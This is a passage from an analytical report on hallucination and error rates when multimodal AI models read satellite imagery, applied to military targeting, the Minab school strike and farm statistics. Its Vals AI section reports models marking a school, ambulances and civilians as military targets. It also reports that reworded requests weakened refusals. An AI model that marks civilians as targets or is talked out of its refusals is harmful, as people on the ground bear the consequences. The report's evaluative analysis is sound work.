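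The team also compared the judges with human labels for 100 random outputs. GPT-5.2 matched the human label 95 times, for a kappa of 0.89. Qwen3-Max matched it 75 times (0.50) and Gemini 3 Pro 67 times (0.32), when chance would have produced about 52 matches. In a majority vote, the two weaker judges can overrule the one that agrees best with people. The overall results would be similar with GPT-5.2 as the only judge, since it found hallucinations in 49% to 64% of each model's outputs. It also gave LLaVA-1.5 the lowest hallucination rate of the eight models, so the tie with GPT-4o isn't due only to poor judging.

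AI judges can miss small details for the same reasons as the models they check. When Liu and colleagues gave the judges close-ups of the relevant areas, Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate, as judged by Gemini 3 Pro, rose from 45% to 61%. The rate rose by less than two points with each of the other two judges. Without the close-ups, Gemini 3 Pro had apparently accepted many false statements because it couldn't see the details that contradicted them.

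An AI judge might also favour models from its own family. Before it had the close-ups, Gemini 3 Pro gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the lowest hallucination rate of the eight models, while GPT-5.2 gave it the third highest. But Qwen3-Max rated Qwen3-VL-4B the worst of all. For RSHalluEval, Zhou and colleagues list each model's scores from two AI checkers, both from the Qwen family. Both checkers ranked Qwen2-VL first, while the experts ranked it third, but the experts' scores for their top four models were too close for this to prove bias.

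Zhou and colleagues also show how much an AI checker depends on having the correct answers. They measured the difference between each checker's rates and the experts' rates as a percentage of the experts' rates. With the reference answers and a prompt to reason step by step, Qwen-VL-Max was off by an average of 6% overall but by 10% to 27% on individual types of error, because some of its mistakes cancelled out in the total.

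With a simpler prompt and no reference answers, the checker's average departure from the experts' ratings on image attributes rose from 19% to 59%, though its overall figure barely changed. A smaller checker, which the team trained to work without reference answers, gave all seven models better overall rates than the experts did. It rated LHRS-Bot 73% hallucination-free on image attributes, compared with the experts' 17%. A user with a new satellite image has no reference answers, so an AI checker is likely to be less reliable in use than in a benchmark that supplies them.

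### Counting

Counting questions have a clear right answer, so they can be scored without a judge. *MME-RealWorld* (2024), a benchmark of questions about large, detailed images, includes 1,298 remote-sensing images and 1,255 questions on counting objects such as aircraft, ships or buildings. The remote-sensing images average more than 5,000 by 5,000 pixels, according to its project page. The table shows the accuracy that Liu and colleagues measured for ten unmodified models on each kind of question.

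| Model | Position | Colour | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.7% | 35.8% | 18.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.7% | 28.0% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 32.4% | 15.9% |
| GeoZero | 57.0% | 44.3% | 15.7% |
| GeoChat | 25.1% | 23.1% | 15.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26.7% | 23.7% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.0% | 46.1% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.2% | 29.2% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 55.5% | 40.2% | 7.6% |
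| GLM-4.6V | 44.9% | 28.2% | 7.5% |

Each question offers five options, so random guessing would score about 20% on counting, and all of these models scored below that. Models that were much better at finding objects were no better at counting them. GeoZero got 57% of the position questions right but only 16% of the counting questions.

The question format may explain how a model can do worse than chance. Each question offers four numbers and a fifth option for when the object is absent. A breakdown in *GeoScope* (2026) shows that the correct answer is usually a number, so a model that can't make out small cars may choose the fifth option and be wrong almost every time. Other models may not answer at all. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-VL failed to give a count for an image with two ships. A low score therefore combines invented objects, missed objects and refusals, and it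 doesn't show how far off a count was.

Newer models do better on the benchmark as a whole. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports 62.1% for the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B, a small 2026 model, but gives no separate score for counting. If the three kinds of question carry equal weight, a model that scored 20% on counting would need to average 83% on position and colour to reach that total. Qwen3.5-9B is therefore probably better at counting than the models in the table, but the total doesn't show how much better.

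Scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable, even though the research teams overlap. GPT-4o scored 28.2% on this benchmark in the first paper and 21.4% in the second, while GeoZero rose from 39.0% to 51.4%. Differences in how researchers run the test can therefore change a model's score by seven to twelve points. Comparisons within the second paper are fairer because Liu and colleagues retested all the available models with identical prompts and scoring. The apparent progress from GPT-4o's 28.2% to Qwen3.5-9B's 62.1% is too large to be explained by testing differences alone.

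Very large images remain difficult. *GeoScope* gives results for an unmodified model on a shortened version of XLRS-Bench, a benchmark for such images. The model correctly answered 47% of 100 questions about counting objects in one region, but only 15% of 60 questions about counting across the whole image. With four options per question, guessing would score 25%. The same model scored 74% on MME-RealWorld's position questions and 64% on its colour questions, so good results on other tasks are a poor guide to whether a model can count.

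### From a test score to an error rate in use

Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the benchmark results above comes from a frontier model of late 2026. Vohra and Xu's eye test included several models from 2026, but it measured how well they read small details and gave no hallucination rate for overhead images. Liu and colleagues' October comparison added Qwen3.5, but its closed models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Frontier models of late 2026 may well hallucinate less, but these studies can't show by how much.

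The tests also cover few kinds of sensor. RSPOPE uses only visible-light images, and RSHalluEval uses only colour and panchromatic ones. RSHBench reports one rate per model and doesn't separate the results by sensor. None of the three gives an error rate for radar or multispectral images, which a model could misread in other ways.

Even a perfect benchmark for a current model would not give its error rate in use, because precision falls when the object is rare, as in the earlier barn example. Suppose a model is right 87% of the time about whether an image tile contains a ship, both when there is one and when there isn't. This matches mPLUG-Owl3's rate for object existence. If only one tile in 100 contains a ship, about 6% of the tiles the model flags will contain one.

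A benchmark can also make a model look worse than it would be in practice. Zhou and colleagues deliberately added misleading questions, which they think are less common in real use. An operator who always asks the same well-tested question about small tiles might see far fewer errors than the model made on the benchmark.

Other differences make benchmarks overstate how accurate a model will be in practice. Many of the test images come from public collections, some of them more than a decade old, and a model may have seen the same images in training. Officials may also need to check images that are hazy or come from a region or season that the collections barely cover.

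Error rates also depend on the unit of measurement. RSHBench counts a long answer with one false detail the same as an answer that is false throughout. In a farm census, that detail might be the number of cattle, or only the colour of a roof, which doesn't affect the total.

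## Reconnaissance: how a misread site can become a target

Militaries call the steps from finding a target to striking it the kill chain. In *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, the commentator benvanroo describes a simplified six-step version from US exercises: identify things of interest, locate them, filter them down to lawful targets, rank those, assign them to units and fire. Benvanroo writes that Maven could perform four of the six steps by 2024.

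Each step uses the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake can carry through to the last. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes these systems as chains of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws.

### From a label to a strike

Suppose a model labels a long building in a walled compound "barracks". An analyst can easily check the label while the image is still attached to it. Once someone enters the label in a database, the entry may contain only a name, a category and coordinates. The next reader may not know how old the image was, or that a model supplied the label.

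The main US target database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases were never connected to it. An analyst can therefore correct a record in one system while planners keep using the old one in another. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

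Maven makes such records much quicker to use. Commanders can ask for a list of targets of a certain type, such as missile batteries, and rank them by importance, as Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven also suggests which unit should attack and with what weapon. If an officer asks for naval facilities in a district, Maven's language model could repeat an error in the database without hallucinating, because it would be reporting the entry accurately.

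Copying can also make weak evidence look stronger. An officer might see the same label in the database, on a map and in a summary that a language model wrote from the database. These look like three sources, but all three come from one reading of one image.

The table follows an invented case in which a school gets the label "barracks".

| Stage | How the wrong label moves on | What could catch it |
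|---|---|---|
| Image | A model or an analyst labels the school "barracks" | A second reader with a sharper or newer image |
| Database | Someone stores the label without the image or its date | An expiry date on the entry, or a link to other databases |
| Target list | Software selects every entry of the right type | A search for signs of civilian use |
| Final review | Reviewers check the entry against the same old image | A comparison of old and current images |
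| After the strike | An assessor confirms the destruction of the building | Reports from the ground, too late for the people inside |

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the final review for fixed sites that the US military selects in advance. People look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they normally ask for a computer-vision check, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel. This check therefore happens only after a person becomes suspicious, and someone looking at an old image has little reason to suspect a change.

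### Searching for something rare

Reconnaissance often means searching a large area for a few objects. Suppose a military divides a region into one million image tiles, of which 100 contain a missile launcher. A model finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly reports one in 0.1% of the empty tiles. It produces 90 true reports and about 1,000 false ones:

precision = 90 ÷ (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

This model is fifty times less likely to raise a false alarm on an empty tile than the barn finder in the earlier example. Its precision is still lower (8% versus 15%) because launchers are a hundred times rarer here than barns were in the first district.

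Public data on real systems is too limited to replace the invented figures. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. It may have improved since then, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate missed launchers from false reports.

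Analysts could check all 1,090 reports in about 91 hours at five minutes each. If they kept 90% of the true reports and rejected 95% of the false ones, 81 true and 50 false reports would remain, and precision would rise to 62%. But if they worked from the same blurred images that misled the model, they might reject only half of the false reports, which would leave 500 and a precision of 14%. An image from another date or type of sensor is therefore likely to help more than a second look at the same picture.

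The model also misses ten launchers. Nobody checks those tiles because the model reported nothing there, so a commander may send aircraft over an area that only appears clear. A stricter cut-off might reduce the false reports to 100 but find only 70 of the launchers. Precision would rise to 41%, but missed launchers would triple to 30.

Without a model, however, people might miss far more. US officers say that human analysts can examine at most 4% of the intelligence that militaries typically collect, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder. If analysts looked at a random 4% of the tiles, they would see about four of the 100 launchers. They would do better in practice because they know where to look. A model with 8% precision could still be very useful for deciding which tiles to examine, but using its output as a list of places to bomb would be indefensible.

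False negatives have different consequences when the search is for civilians. If a model overlooks a playground beside a barracks, the result may be a strike on children.

### Three ways to be wrong about a site

A school can be labeled a military site because a model misperceives the image. For example, the model might describe a courtyard with goalposts and painted lines as a parade ground. A closer view, a better model or a careful analyst could correct this hallucination.

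The label can also be wrong because the image is out of date, as with the demolished barn mentioned earlier. Correcting it requires a newer image and someone who checks the date of the old one.

Sometimes a building's use can't be seen from above. A plain two-storey block might contain classrooms, offices or beds, and even a sharp, recent image may not show which. A model that labels such a block "barracks" without other evidence is hallucinating. That evidence could come from a business directory, street-level photographs or someone who knows the town.

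Real cases can mix these errors. A new image may show a wall and a sports pitch that weren't there before, which suggest a school without proving it. A careful reader would report that the site has changed and may be civilian. That report would justify looking for other evidence before anyone attacked the site.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation the newspaper ran in September, puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

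Other counts differ. Klare gives more than 170 deaths, most of them children. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare* says Amnesty International reported 156, including 120 children, using Iranian data that nobody could independently verify. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) attributes a toll of more than 150 to Iran and says the agency could not reach the site to check. According to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, an Associated Press reconstruction that drew on names and ages collected by the monitoring group found that the strike killed more than 100 schoolchildren.

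The missiles probably hit what their operators aimed at, so the mistake was most likely in what the planners believed about the school building. In an analysis carried by TribLive, The New York Times found that precision strikes hit at least six Revolutionary Guard buildings as well as the school. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, reviewed the images and called the hits on all the buildings, including the school, "picture perfect".

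Satellite images contained evidence against that belief. Images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the wall to 2015. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, the Los Angeles Times reports.

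A label from 2013 would therefore have been out of date by 2026, although it might have been a fair reading of the image at the time. The Philadelphia Inquirer adds that the school may still have had ties to the Revolutionary Guard's navy. A satellite image can't show whether it did, but children were in the building either way.

### How the explanations developed

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common kind of human error in wartime. A week later, Albergotti reported a similar view from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound had probably been on a list that the military had compiled over decades and that US Central Command (Centcom) maintains. In their account, people had failed to notice the changes in the satellite images, and either missed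 public information about the school or didn't add it to the database. Just Security cites reports that Centcom officers took the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data without checking them against current imagery.

In June, the Los Angeles Times reported that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, as The Decoder recounts. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, and nobody updated its entry.

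According to Common Dreams, CNN's sources said senior officers received more general warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was out of date but went ahead for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab, also citing CNN, says analysts couldn't update all the information before the strikes began.

The September investigation described a larger role for AI. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from many smaller failures, according to the Los Angeles Times. The White House wanted an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to check targets. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The Minab site went into Maven with its old military classification and came out among the targets recommended for the first day.

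The officials also said some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI. The staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Human checks had also weakened. The Pentagon had cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no member of any such team reviewed the site. These reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine. The Decoder says it is also unclear whether anyone started target vetting, an optional process that tests the intelligence behind a target.

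The officials who spoke in March said that new technology had probably not caused the mistake. Those who spoke in September said that staff had relied on AI to catch a mistake already in the data. Both accounts are consistent with an old label, assigned by a person, that passed through a fast, partly automated process without a proper check.

None of these accounts reports that a model misidentified the school as a military building in an image. According to The New York Times, Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but didn't directly create targets. Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents. Hallucination is not an established cause of the strike. It remains possible, since the details of the inquiry are secret, but the old database entry is enough to explain the error.

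The evidence for all this is weaker than the number of reports suggests. Most of it comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect themselves or their units. The June and September accounts aren't fully independent, since Bloomberg says it also reported the analyst's note in June. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* lists AI as the main cause of the risk, but a machine assigned that category. In the entry's title, an AI system is only "reportedly implicated".

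### What officials have found

The United States has not published a finding. By September, the Pentagon's inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports, citing CNN, that the military had also delayed a related intelligence review. In November, a Pentagon official declined to discuss the strike because the investigation was still going on, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*.

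The latest official finding came in September, when the UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and, separately, in the town of Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reports. The finding is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

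### How current models read the same site

In November 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI tested whether current AI models would mark the school as a target. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), its report, describes three sets of tests, one of which used real satellite images of Minab. The images dated from 2024 and 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, so they showed the wall between the school and the military compound.

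The researchers asked each model 32 times to identify military targets by giving coordinates or drawing boxes, sometimes with a limit of three targets. They counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell within its outline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked it in 22 of the 32 trials (69%). That was twice the rate of any model from another company, according to a second NDTV report. OpenAI's three models never marked it on plain requests.

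With so few trials, the 95% interval for Claude's rate runs from about 51% to 82%. Zero in 32 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, so OpenAI's models might occasionally mark the school in a longer test. These intervals apply only to repeated questions about one place, Minab, and a model might do better or worse at another site.

The scores also depend on how often a model complies with the request, not just on whether it recognises the site. Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 92% of its responses to satellite images, while Opus 4.5, released a year earlier, did so in 6%, NDTV reports. At that rate, Opus 4.5 would rarely have marked the school even if it couldn't tell a school from a barracks. Rewording the requests weakened refusals and led all three OpenAI models to mark the school in some trials, so their score of zero doesn't prove that they had recognised it.

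If the 92% covers the same trials, Opus 5.5 marked the school in about three quarters of the responses in which it marked anything. This suggests it misread the site, but it might have either missed the wall or detected it and still classified the building as part of the base. The scoring may also count one large box around the whole compound as marking the school, which would be an imprecise answer but not a specific claim that the school was military.

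Vals AI did not examine how often the models' targets were correct or lawful, or how well the models would perform in actual US military work. A model that marked every building in the image would also have marked the school every time. To judge how well a model separates military from civilian buildings, researchers would need to know how many of its other marks were correct.

According to NDTV, the researchers had no access to the models that companies adapt for government, and they left out legal checks and human review. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues more generally that tests of models reveal little about how people use them under pressure in a military hierarchy. The school was also famous by November, so a model might have recognised the site from news reports rather than the image. The test also does not show that Claude had any part in the February strike.

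An Anthropic spokesperson said the examples in the report clearly broke the company's rules and that it bans users who do such things. The spokesperson said the test assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real operation, and added that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic also called the results "not acceptable" and said it had begun work on more safeguards before the report appeared. The company is right that the test is limited to image recognition, but a reconnaissance system would need that ability from the model.

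The tests with drone images, most of them synthetic, produced similar errors. NDTV reported that Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and 14 separate civilians in a single scene. If an ambulance was clearly visible, the model may have misread it, or recognised it and marked it anyway. A blurred image or an old database entry can't explain such an error.

### Whether AI checks could have caught the error

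Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake in Minab. Software can compare far more images and documents than people can, and the evidence was available. Satellite images showed the new wall and entrance, and Reuters reports that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts similarly argue for automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any mismatch.

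In the Vals test, a leading model with recent images marked the school in most trials, which weakens the claim that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake. The test is weaker evidence against using AI as a check, because Vals asked the models to mark military targets, which invites them to find some. An AI checker would answer different questions, such as what has changed at the site since 2013 and whether anything suggests civilian use. It could also search the web for the building's name, which would help when an image can't show what the building is used for.

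False alarms also do less harm when AI checks planned targets than when it searches for new ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned targets are wrong, and the check flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the rest. It would raise about 107 flags, of which 8 would be right, a precision of about 7%. Many flags would be false because real bases also build walls and sports pitches. That precision is roughly as poor as in the launcher search, but a false flag leads only to a further review or a delayed strike.

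The two wrong targets that pass the check are a greater danger, especially if reviewers treat every unflagged target as cleared. Some Centcom staff apparently made that mistake with Maven, expecting it to flag stale intelligence. This automation bias could reduce the benefit of a new check.

The most serious objection to the argument is that people had already found the problem. An analyst had recorded the changes at the site in 2019, and, if CNN's sources are right, senior officers knew the target list was out of date. A warning from an AI system could have ended up in the same unconnected tool as the analyst's note, or officers in a hurry could have overridden it. An AI check would probably have helped only if it could read the note, or if planners could not approve a flagged target until someone had looked at a current image.

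Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tools have caught some anomalies. A count of those anomalies would not show how many wrong entries the tools miss. Measuring that would require a set of targets whose true use investigators had established independently.

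## Farm counts: how misreadings bias totals of crops, animals and buildings

A farm statistic can still be accurate when thousands of fields are misread if the errors cancel out, or if someone measures them and corrects the total. How much a misread image can distort the total depends on whether the figures come from a census, a sample survey or a map.

### A census, a survey and a crop map

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) produces all three through its National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS). Every five years, NASS tries to reach every farm through its Census of Agriculture. The law requires people to respond, and PolicyRisk's *USDA Plans 2027 Farm Census Revival to Map American Agriculture* gives an estimate of about 4.05 million respondents for the next one. The census collects crop acreage and livestock numbers, according to USDA's *FY 2027 Chapter 19 NASS*, and also production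 expenses, which no satellite can measure.

Even a census misses farms, particularly small ones that aren't on the mailing list. The National Academies' *Toward a 21st Century National Data Infrastructure* (2023) explains that NASS uses the June Area Survey to adjust its totals for missing, unresponsive and misclassified farms. The survey covers randomly selected areas of land, so it can find farms that aren't on the list.

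A sample survey collects answers from some farms and scales them up. If each sampled farm represents 50 farms, its maize counts 50 times. Farmers may decline the surveys behind NASS's county crop estimates, and NASS then gives more weight to similar farms that did respond. The estimate will be wrong if the farms that refused grow different crops from those that responded.

A satellite crop map covers every field, including those of farmers who refuse to answer surveys. NASS's map, the Cropland Data Layer, gives each 10-metre pixel in the 48 contiguous states one of more than 100 labels, such as maize, soybeans or open water. The map has no sampling error because it covers all the land, but any label can be wrong.

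### What AI does in US farm statistics

The Cropland Data Layer is the clearest use of AI in these programmes. According to NASS's *Cropland Data Layers*, the 2025 map came from a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each vote on what a pixel shows. The software learns from fields whose crops farmers have reported to another USDA agency. It uses images from the whole growing season, which helps because two crops that look alike in May may look different in August.

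NASS says the map correctly labels 85% to 95% of the land under major crops. Across all crop categories, overall accuracy was 81.6% for 2023 and 75.4% for 2025. NASS changed both the map and its accuracy test in 2024, so the drop doesn't prove that the map got worse, but accuracy also fell by two percentage points between 2024 and 2025 under the new test. Many of the errors are one crop mislabeled as another. *Accuracy, Bias, and Improvements in Mapping Crops and Cropland* found that at least 97% of the land mapped as cropland was cropland in every year since 2008.

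NASS doesn't publish pixel counts as official acreage. For its internal estimates, it adjusts the mapped area using a regression that relates the map to survey data, and calls the result an "Adjusted Census by Satellite". The board that sets official figures then receives these estimates as a supplement to other evidence.

County figures depend less directly on the map. NASS's *Row Crops County Estimates Methodology and Quality Measures* (2026) describes statistical models that estimate acreage by combining survey results with records from two other USDA agencies. NASS then adjusts the county figures to match the official state totals, so an error in the map could affect them only through a state total.

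The map also helps NASS choose where to send its interviewers. Sandborn, Mueller and colleagues describe in *NASS Geospatial applications from the cropland data layer* how NASS uses the map to divide land into groups for the June Area Survey. Mapping errors make this survey less precise but don't bias it, because a maize-growing area put in the wrong group still has a known chance of selection.

NASS researchers have also tested machine learning on the census list, using administrative records instead of images. *Using machine learning algorithms to identify farms* covers the records whose farm status was uncertain, which made up 12% of the list for the 2017 census. The preferred model identified 80.5% of the farms but only 45.3% of the non-farms. At those rates, it would label about 61% of these records as farms when only 24% were. The researchers accepted the false positives because later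 checks could remove them, whereas a missed farm might never be recovered. That is sensible for screening, but using the model to count the farms among these records would give about two and a half times the true number.

After years of falling response rates, USDA announced on 1 September, in *Secretary Rollins Unveils Plan to Modernize Agricultural Data Collection* (2026), that it plans to test whether administrative records, satellite data and modelling could become the main basis for acreage and yield estimates. It will run them in parallel with the existing methods, and it promises human oversight of AI and publication of validation results. Smith (2026), in *USDA launching new data modernization program*, reported that a data modernisation pilot involving thousands of producers had launched by late November.

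None of these documents describes a multimodal model reading overhead images for official estimates. The plan's conversational tool, AgStatBot, helps people find and interpret figures that NASS has already published, so a misleading answer could confuse a user but wouldn't change the official total.

### Why the errors do not cancel

Suppose maize covers 10% of a region. A model finds 90% of the maize but also labels 5% of the other land as maize:

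mapped share = (0.10 × 0.90) + (0.90 × 0.05) = 0.135

The map shows maize on 13.5% of the land, 35% more than the true area. The model misses maize on 1% of the region but mislabels other land as maize on 4.5%. The second figure is larger because the region has nine times as much other land as maize. The table applies the same error rates to regions with different amounts of maize.

| True maize share | Mapped share | Error in the total |
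|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.7% | 235% too high |
| 10% | 13.5% | 35% too high |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | None |
| 60% | 56% | 7% too low |

The maize total is right only where maize covers a third of the land. A model that passes a test in such a region could give a badly wrong total in one where maize is rare, even if it classifies individual fields equally well in both.

In practice, NASS finds that pixel counts are usually below official estimates, which is consistent with the same arithmetic. If the model mislabelled only 0.5% of the other land, the mapped share in the 10% region would be 9.45%, or 5.5% too low. An analyst therefore can't assume that a map overstates or understates a crop without measuring both kinds of error.

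A steady bias doesn't cancel in a comparison of two years, either. If drought cuts the true maize share from 10% to 8%, the mapped share in the original example falls from 13.5% to 11.8%. Maize has declined by 20%, but the map shows a decline of less than 13% because most of the false maize remains.

### Correcting the total with a reference sample

A reference sample can fix the total without fixing the map. An agency picks random places within each map class and establishes what is growing there, ideally by visiting. It then calculates:

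estimated share = sum over map classes of (class share of the map × share of that class found to be maize)

In the example, inspectors check 300 places that the map labels as maize and 700 that it labels as something else. They find maize at two thirds of the 300, and at about eight of the 700, or 1.16%:

estimated share = (0.135 × 0.667) + (0.865 × 0.0116) = 0.10

The estimate removes the false maize and restores the maize that the map missed. It still has a margin of error because the inspectors checked only a sample. For each class, the calculation uses its share of the map (W), the share found to be maize (p) and the number of checks (n):

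95% margin = 1.96 × √[sum over map classes of W² × p × (1 − p) ÷ (n − 1)]

The margin of error is about 1 percentage point, so the agency could report maize on 9% to 11% of the region. Without a map, 1,000 random field visits would give a margin of about 1.9 points, and reducing it to about 1 point would take roughly 3,500 visits. So even a map that overstates maize by 35% can save about 2,500 visits.

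This approach follows the standard guidance, which Pontus Olofsson and colleagues published in 2014 as *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change*. They recommend sampling by a known random procedure, using reference labels of higher quality than the map, and reporting the corrected area with its margin of error rather than counting pixels. The guidance concerns maps of change, but the same calculation works for crops in a single year.

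### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a similar idea to almost any model output, including counts. The estimate starts with the model's average prediction over the whole area, then adds the average error from a random sample:

estimate = average prediction + average of (true value − prediction) in the sample

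Suppose a multimodal model counts cattle in 10,000 image tiles and reports an average of 12 per tile, or 120,000 in all. People count the cattle in 200 randomly chosen tiles and find an average of three fewer per tile than the model did. The corrected average is 9, for a total of 90,000. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 cattle per tile, the 95% margin of error for the corrected total is about 14,000.

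The correction works even if the model often invents cows, because it doesn't depend on why the model was wrong. But the calculation requires a number for every tile, so the agency must decide in advance how to treat a refusal or an answer such as "a small herd". It must also keep the instructions and the model version fixed. If the supplier updates the model halfway through, a sample from the first half is weak evidence about errors in the second.

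For the maize map, 1,000 checks spread at random over the whole region would give a margin of about 1.4 percentage points with this method. Sampling each map class separately gives a margin of 1 point because it puts more checks where the map is most often wrong. Analysts can also combine the two methods.

With a weak model, prediction-powered inference can give worse estimates than ignoring the model. In the maize example, this would happen if the map were wrong in more than about 9% of places. A later version of the method avoids most of this loss by giving less weight to predictions that don't help.

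### When the correction fails

Both methods assume the reference labels are correct. Suppose maize covers 10% of the area, and the inspectors identify all of it but also mistake 1% of the other places for maize. The estimate rises to about 10.9%, which overstates the total by 9%. The margin of error would not reflect this mistake, since it measures only the variation due to random sampling.

*New Directions in Mapping the Earth's Surface* (See, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests creating reference data by having a multimodal model and volunteers label images, then keeping the places where they agree and nobody is unsure. This could produce plenty of useful training data, but it would have two weaknesses as a reference sample for totals. If the model confuses maize and sorghum in the same way as the map being checked, it would confirm the map's errors. Dropping the doubtful places would also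 remove the ones where the map is most likely to be wrong.

Before 2016, NASS tested its crop map only on land at least 30 metres inside field boundaries. This made the published accuracy somewhat too high, because pixels at the edges often mix two kinds of land and are harder to label. NASS now includes edge pixels in its tests.

A large reference set doesn't help if it isn't random. NASS trains and tests the crop labels on records from farmers in government programmes, and it acknowledges that these records are not a true probability sample and lean towards subsidised crops. The records cover far more fields than inspectors could visit, but an analyst who used them to correct the total for an unsubsidised vegetable would have to assume that the map's error rates are the same for fields outside the programmes.

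Correcting totals is also difficult for small areas and rare crops. A thousand checks across a state with 100 counties leave about ten per county, too few for a separate correction. Applying the state's correction to every county would bring back the original bias, because the share of mapped maize that is real depends on how common maize is in each county. For a crop on 0.1% of the land, 700 checks outside its map class might find none of the missed fields. The estimated missed area would then be zero, with a margin of error of zero, even if the map had missed half of the crop.

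### Counting animals and buildings

Crops stay in place for a season, but animals move and many live under roofs. USDA bases its livestock and poultry numbers on surveys, according to NASS's *Supporting Statement*. An overhead count can supplement the surveys for cattle on open pasture if the image is sharp enough to tell cows from horses.

Errors also vary with how close together the animals are. In a tight herd, several cows can merge into one shape, so the model counts too few. On a nearly empty range, the model can mistake rocks and bushes for cattle and count too many. A reference sample should therefore include both crowded and empty tiles. Checking only tiles where the model found animals would not reveal herds it missed entirely.

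Large farm buildings are easier to find. In *Deep learning to map concentrated animal feeding operations* (2019), Cassandra Handan-Nader and Daniel Ho trained an image classifier, rather than a multimodal model, to find poultry farms in North Carolina. It found 589 likely sites that an earlier manual search had missed, an increase of 15%, so people searching by hand can undercount too.

A building count doesn't give an animal count, though. If an agency assumes that each barn holds 25,000 chickens, a model that reports 50 nonexistent barns adds 1.25 million chickens to the total. A real but empty barn adds 25,000, and no overhead image of the roof would reveal the error. The agency would have to ask the farmer or check another record.

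The definition of a tree can affect a count as much as the accuracy of detection. Martin Brandt and colleagues (2020) used deep learning to count more than 1.8 billion trees in the West African Sahara, Sahel and neighbouring areas. They deliberately excluded saplings by counting only trees with crowns larger than three square metres. A farm agency that wanted to know how many young fruit trees had survived would need a different count.

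In all these cases, the boxes drawn by a specialist detector are easier to check than a multimodal model's answer that gives only a total, such as "47 cattle". The counting scores discussed earlier give little reason to trust such a number unchecked.

### What tests on farm images have shown

There is little evidence on how well multimodal models count farms from above. In one of the closest tests, See and colleagues gave ChatGPT a satellite image and asked for the main land cover in a marked square, and it correctly answered vegetation and agricultural fields. This single answer shows that the task is possible, but not how often the model gets it wrong.

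In a larger test, the team had ChatGPT assess building damage in 100 images from after a hurricane in Haiti, and its average F1 score was 0.85. The researchers chose images in which at least four of six volunteers had seen damage, so they apparently included no undamaged buildings. If so, ChatGPT missed about a quarter of the damage, and a program that always answered "damaged" would have scored a perfect 1. The test also couldn't show how often ChatGPT would report damage to an intact barn.

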